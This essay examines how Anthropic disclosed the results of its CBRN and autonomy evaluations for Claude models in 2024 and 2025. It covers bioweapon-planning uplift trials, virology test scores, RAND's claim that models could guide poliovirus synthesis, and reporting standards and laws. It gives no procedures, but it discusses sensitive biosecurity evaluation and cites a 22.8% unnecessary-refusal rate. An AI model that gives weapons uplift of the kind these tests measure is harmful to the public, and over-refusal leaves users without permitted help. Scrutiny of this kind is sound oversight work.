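However, Anthropic wrote that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gains in autonomy crossed no new thresholds "beyond those already reached by" the upgraded Sonnet, which implies that the older model had reached some. Anthropic did not name them. The threshold for two-to-eight-hour software tasks is probably not one of them, because even the newer model solved only 23% of the hard problems, well below the required 50%. Anthropic may have meant lower marks that it used to track progress, or the wording may be loose. A list of thresholds in the October addendum would have made this clear.

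### What the planning trial adds

The planning trial most closely matches the RSP's weapons threshold of these tests. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had the internet, and the other group also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

Outside participants scored an average of 24% without Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 50% with it. Anthropic employees averaged 27% without it and 57% with it. Both increases are about 2.1-fold. Anthropic considered a real-world increase of up to 2.8 times acceptable and an increase of five times or more a significant additional risk. No participant produced a convincing plan without critical failures, although one employee scored 91%.

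Anthropic said the upgraded Sonnet performed comparably. If so, the help it gave was well above what Anthropic had called minor for Opus, but below the limit. The margin is uncertain because the company did not say how many people took part or what its error margins, which were as wide as 21 points, meant. If the true averages for outside participants were 20% and 56%, the increase would be exactly 2.8 times.

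The margin is clearer on the bioweapons knowledge questions. A score of 17 out of 33 has a 95% interval of about 11 to 23 questions, below the limit of 27. This interval does not account for disagreement among the human graders, which Anthropic acknowledged as a source of variation. The questions are also private, and Reed and colleagues note that without an example, readers cannot tell whether such a test requires factual recall or planning.

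According to the card, Anthropic ran no chemical, radiological or nuclear tests of its own in February 2025. For chemical risks, it drew on analysis by the UK and US institutes. For radiological and nuclear risks, it had worked since February 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US nuclear weapons agency, which shared only high-level results. If Anthropic worked the same way in 2024, the "automated tests of CBRN knowledge" in the addenda were mostly tests of biology, which readers could not have known.

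Deloitte's experts also questioned Claude models about weapons development. According to Anthropic, they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes gave more accurate and relevant information than the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that it still made critical errors that would have prevented real-world success.

The card also compares the models' behavior. On an internal set of harmful and borderline prompts, for example, the upgraded Sonnet broke Anthropic's response policies 0.2% of the time and refused unnecessarily 22.8% of the time.

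### How much does the virology result matter?

The biosecurity group SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), whose questions cover how to carry out laboratory methods and fix failed experiments. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a later model, the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which require images. Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions.

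Anthropic used the hardest format, in which a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect one. With five statements, a random guesser would succeed once in 32 tries, compared with once in five on an ordinary multiple-choice question, which partly explains why experts score so low. Anthropic also found that experts did well only in their own subfields, so a model with broad knowledge can beat their average without matching the best specialist on any subject. Anthropic's limit therefore required expert performance in every subfield, and the card does not make clear whether the upgraded Sonnet achieved it.

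The result still makes US AISI's tests less reassuring. In those tests, the upgraded Sonnet did much worse than experts at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. As with UK AISI's biology results, different questions and experts may explain the gap.

But answering questions is different from succeeding in a laboratory. Someone running an experiment has to notice that it has failed, describe the problem accurately and carry out the advice, while a VCT question describes the problem for the model. No novices took part, so the test can't show how much a person with little training would gain. *Beam Model Technical Report* likewise describes the VCT as a measure of relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

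The VCT result therefore justifies studying the model more closely, but it is not enough to overturn the ASL-2 verdict. If Anthropic had the result in October, publishing it then would have helped readers.

### Brent and McKelvey's challenge to the verdict

A more direct challenge came from RAND, an American policy research organization. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) reports conversations with three models from 2024: the upgraded Sonnet, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The abstract of the June 2025 version is ambiguous about which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was used, but RAND's page lists it as "Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new)".

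Brent and McKelvey tested whether the models could guide someone through producing a live virus from synthetic DNA, using poliovirus as the example. They judged the instructions accurate and concluded that the models could already help motivated users develop biological weapons. If that is right, the upgraded Sonnet may have met the RSP's weapons threshold.

Much of Brent and McKelvey's argument is about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing something and find hard to put into words. They argue that a model can describe many of the necessary steps in words, so developers are wrong to treat tacit knowledge as a barrier that a chatbot can't remove, as they often do. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives in 2011 without formal training.

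That case shows that a determined amateur can learn dangerous techniques from written sources. It is weaker evidence about AI, since he managed without a language model and making explosives requires different skills from growing a virus. The case was also chosen because he succeeded, and a fair estimate of the barrier must include people who tried and failed.

The conversations have a similar limitation. They show that the model could give accurate guidance to people who knew what to ask and could recognize a good answer, but a novice might ask the wrong question or overlook a mistake. The study also did not measure how much further novices would get with the model than with the online resources of 2023, which was the comparison in the RSP. Nobody carried out the instructions.

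Anthropic's planning trial addresses part of this, because it involved novices and a control group. The novices' plans contained critical errors even with a model's help, which counts against the strongest version of Brent and McKelvey's claim. But a real attacker could spend months on a plan rather than 12 hours, and correct errors along the way.

The disagreement depends heavily on how much tacit knowledge matters, and Anthropic itself was unsure about that. It wrote that the experts it surveyed generally thought tacit knowledge was important, but that some thought it was overstated as a barrier. The October verdict is easier to defend if the barrier is high, but looks too confident if it is low, because accurate written guidance would then be much of what an attacker lacks. Either way, Anthropic should have included its reasoning on this point in the addendum.

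### Would publishing more have been dangerous?

There are good reasons to keep some biology results private, as UK AISI did. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key evidence about attackers' technical bottlenecks and about safety assessments stays confidential to prevent misuse. Anthropic likewise left some CBRN thresholds and results out of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card as sensitive, but shared its complete assessment with outside testers.

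Anthropic could have published most of what it left out without helping an attacker or making a test less reliable. Published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which is a reason to withhold the questions but not the scores.

| Omitted item | Risk of publishing it | Published since? |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN scores | Low for an overall score, higher for scores on each step towards a weapon | Partly, for the upgraded Sonnet |
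| Human baselines | Very low | For some tests |
| Cyber solve rates | Very low | Yes, for the upgraded Sonnet |
| Threshold values | Low, unless a threshold describes a sensitive task | For many tests, with the 2025 limits |
| Number of questions | Very low | For some tests |
| Elicitation methods | Low for tools and attempts, high for ways around refusals | In general terms |
| Haiku's risk results | The same as for the Sonnets | No |

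The joint test report supports this assessment. US AISI and UK AISI published scores and detailed methods for the upgraded Sonnet within a month of its release, including the instructions for an automated grader. They withheld UK AISI's biology results, which suggests they could separate the sensitive material from the rest.

Anthropic has since used redaction itself, in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). The report is a public version of an internal document, and it lists company secrets, information that could help attackers, and unfinished analysis as the reasons for the cuts. Readers at least know that something is missing and why.

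The addenda's verdicts are harder to check because Anthropic left out the numbers. The best defence of this omission is that Anthropic had no clear duty to publish more. By its account, neither release had triggered the full protocol, so the RSP did not require a published summary. Many developers disclosed little at the time, and criticizing only those that publish something could encourage them to publish less.

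### How the addenda compare with a later reporting standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- the threat that a test is relevant to
- how the testers built and graded it
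- how they elicited the model's performance
- the results, including their uncertainty
- human or other baselines
- what the developer concludes, and what would have changed its mind

STREAM gives full, half or no credit for each criterion. It measures only the quality of reporting, so a well-documented but badly designed test can score highly. The first version does not cover red-teaming or trials with human participants. It appeared more than a year after June Sonnet, so Anthropic could not have followed it in 2024.

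By this standard, both addenda would rate very poorly for how they report their automated CBRN tests. Neither includes an example question, the number of questions, a score or a human baseline. The June addendum might earn partial credit for explaining how Anthropic dealt with refusals, and both might earn some for stating an overall conclusion.

McCaslin and colleagues designed the standard to take little effort to follow, and a few sentences can satisfy many of its criteria. Anthropic could have given the number of questions, the model's score, the experts' score and the limit in a single sentence. The standard also lets a developer show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement instead. The institutes were already testing the upgraded Sonnet, so this would have been practical in October.

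McCaslin and colleagues argue that outsiders need such details to avoid both too much caution and too little. They also point to industries in which companies controlled the evidence about their own products. The drug maker Merck, for example, obscured data on the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx. Nothing suggests that Anthropic hid a dangerous result in 2024, but readers of the addenda could not have ruled it out.

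Later reports also fell short of the standard. Reed and colleagues applied it to three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The Opus 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria for its best-documented test. None of the three reports included an example question or full details of elicitation.

### Legal duties and Anthropic's current practice

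Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must generally describe and justify any redactions.

SB 53 requires summaries rather than scores, so a document like the October addendum might come close to satisfying it for the upgraded Sonnet, but less so for Haiku, which has no separate results. The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Anthropic never published how much computation it used to train any of the three models, so outsiders can't be sure the law would have applied.

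The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, relies more on a regulator. Companies that sign it agree to send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model that poses systemic risk, and to publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk. Under such a system, Anthropic could have withheld the sensitive CBRN results from the public but still given them to a regulator with the authority to question them.

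Anthropic's practice has changed more than these minimum requirements would suggest. In February 2026 it released Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-tier model like the upgraded Sonnet, with a full system card in which it explained its reasoning for the release under its RSP. The late 2025 card for the larger Claude Opus 4.5 has about 14 pages on CBRN and separate headings for ten biological evaluations, including an uplift trial and red-teaming with the US institute. In the October 2024 addendum, apart from a short point about computer use, Anthropic described its CBRN tests in two sentences and their results in one.
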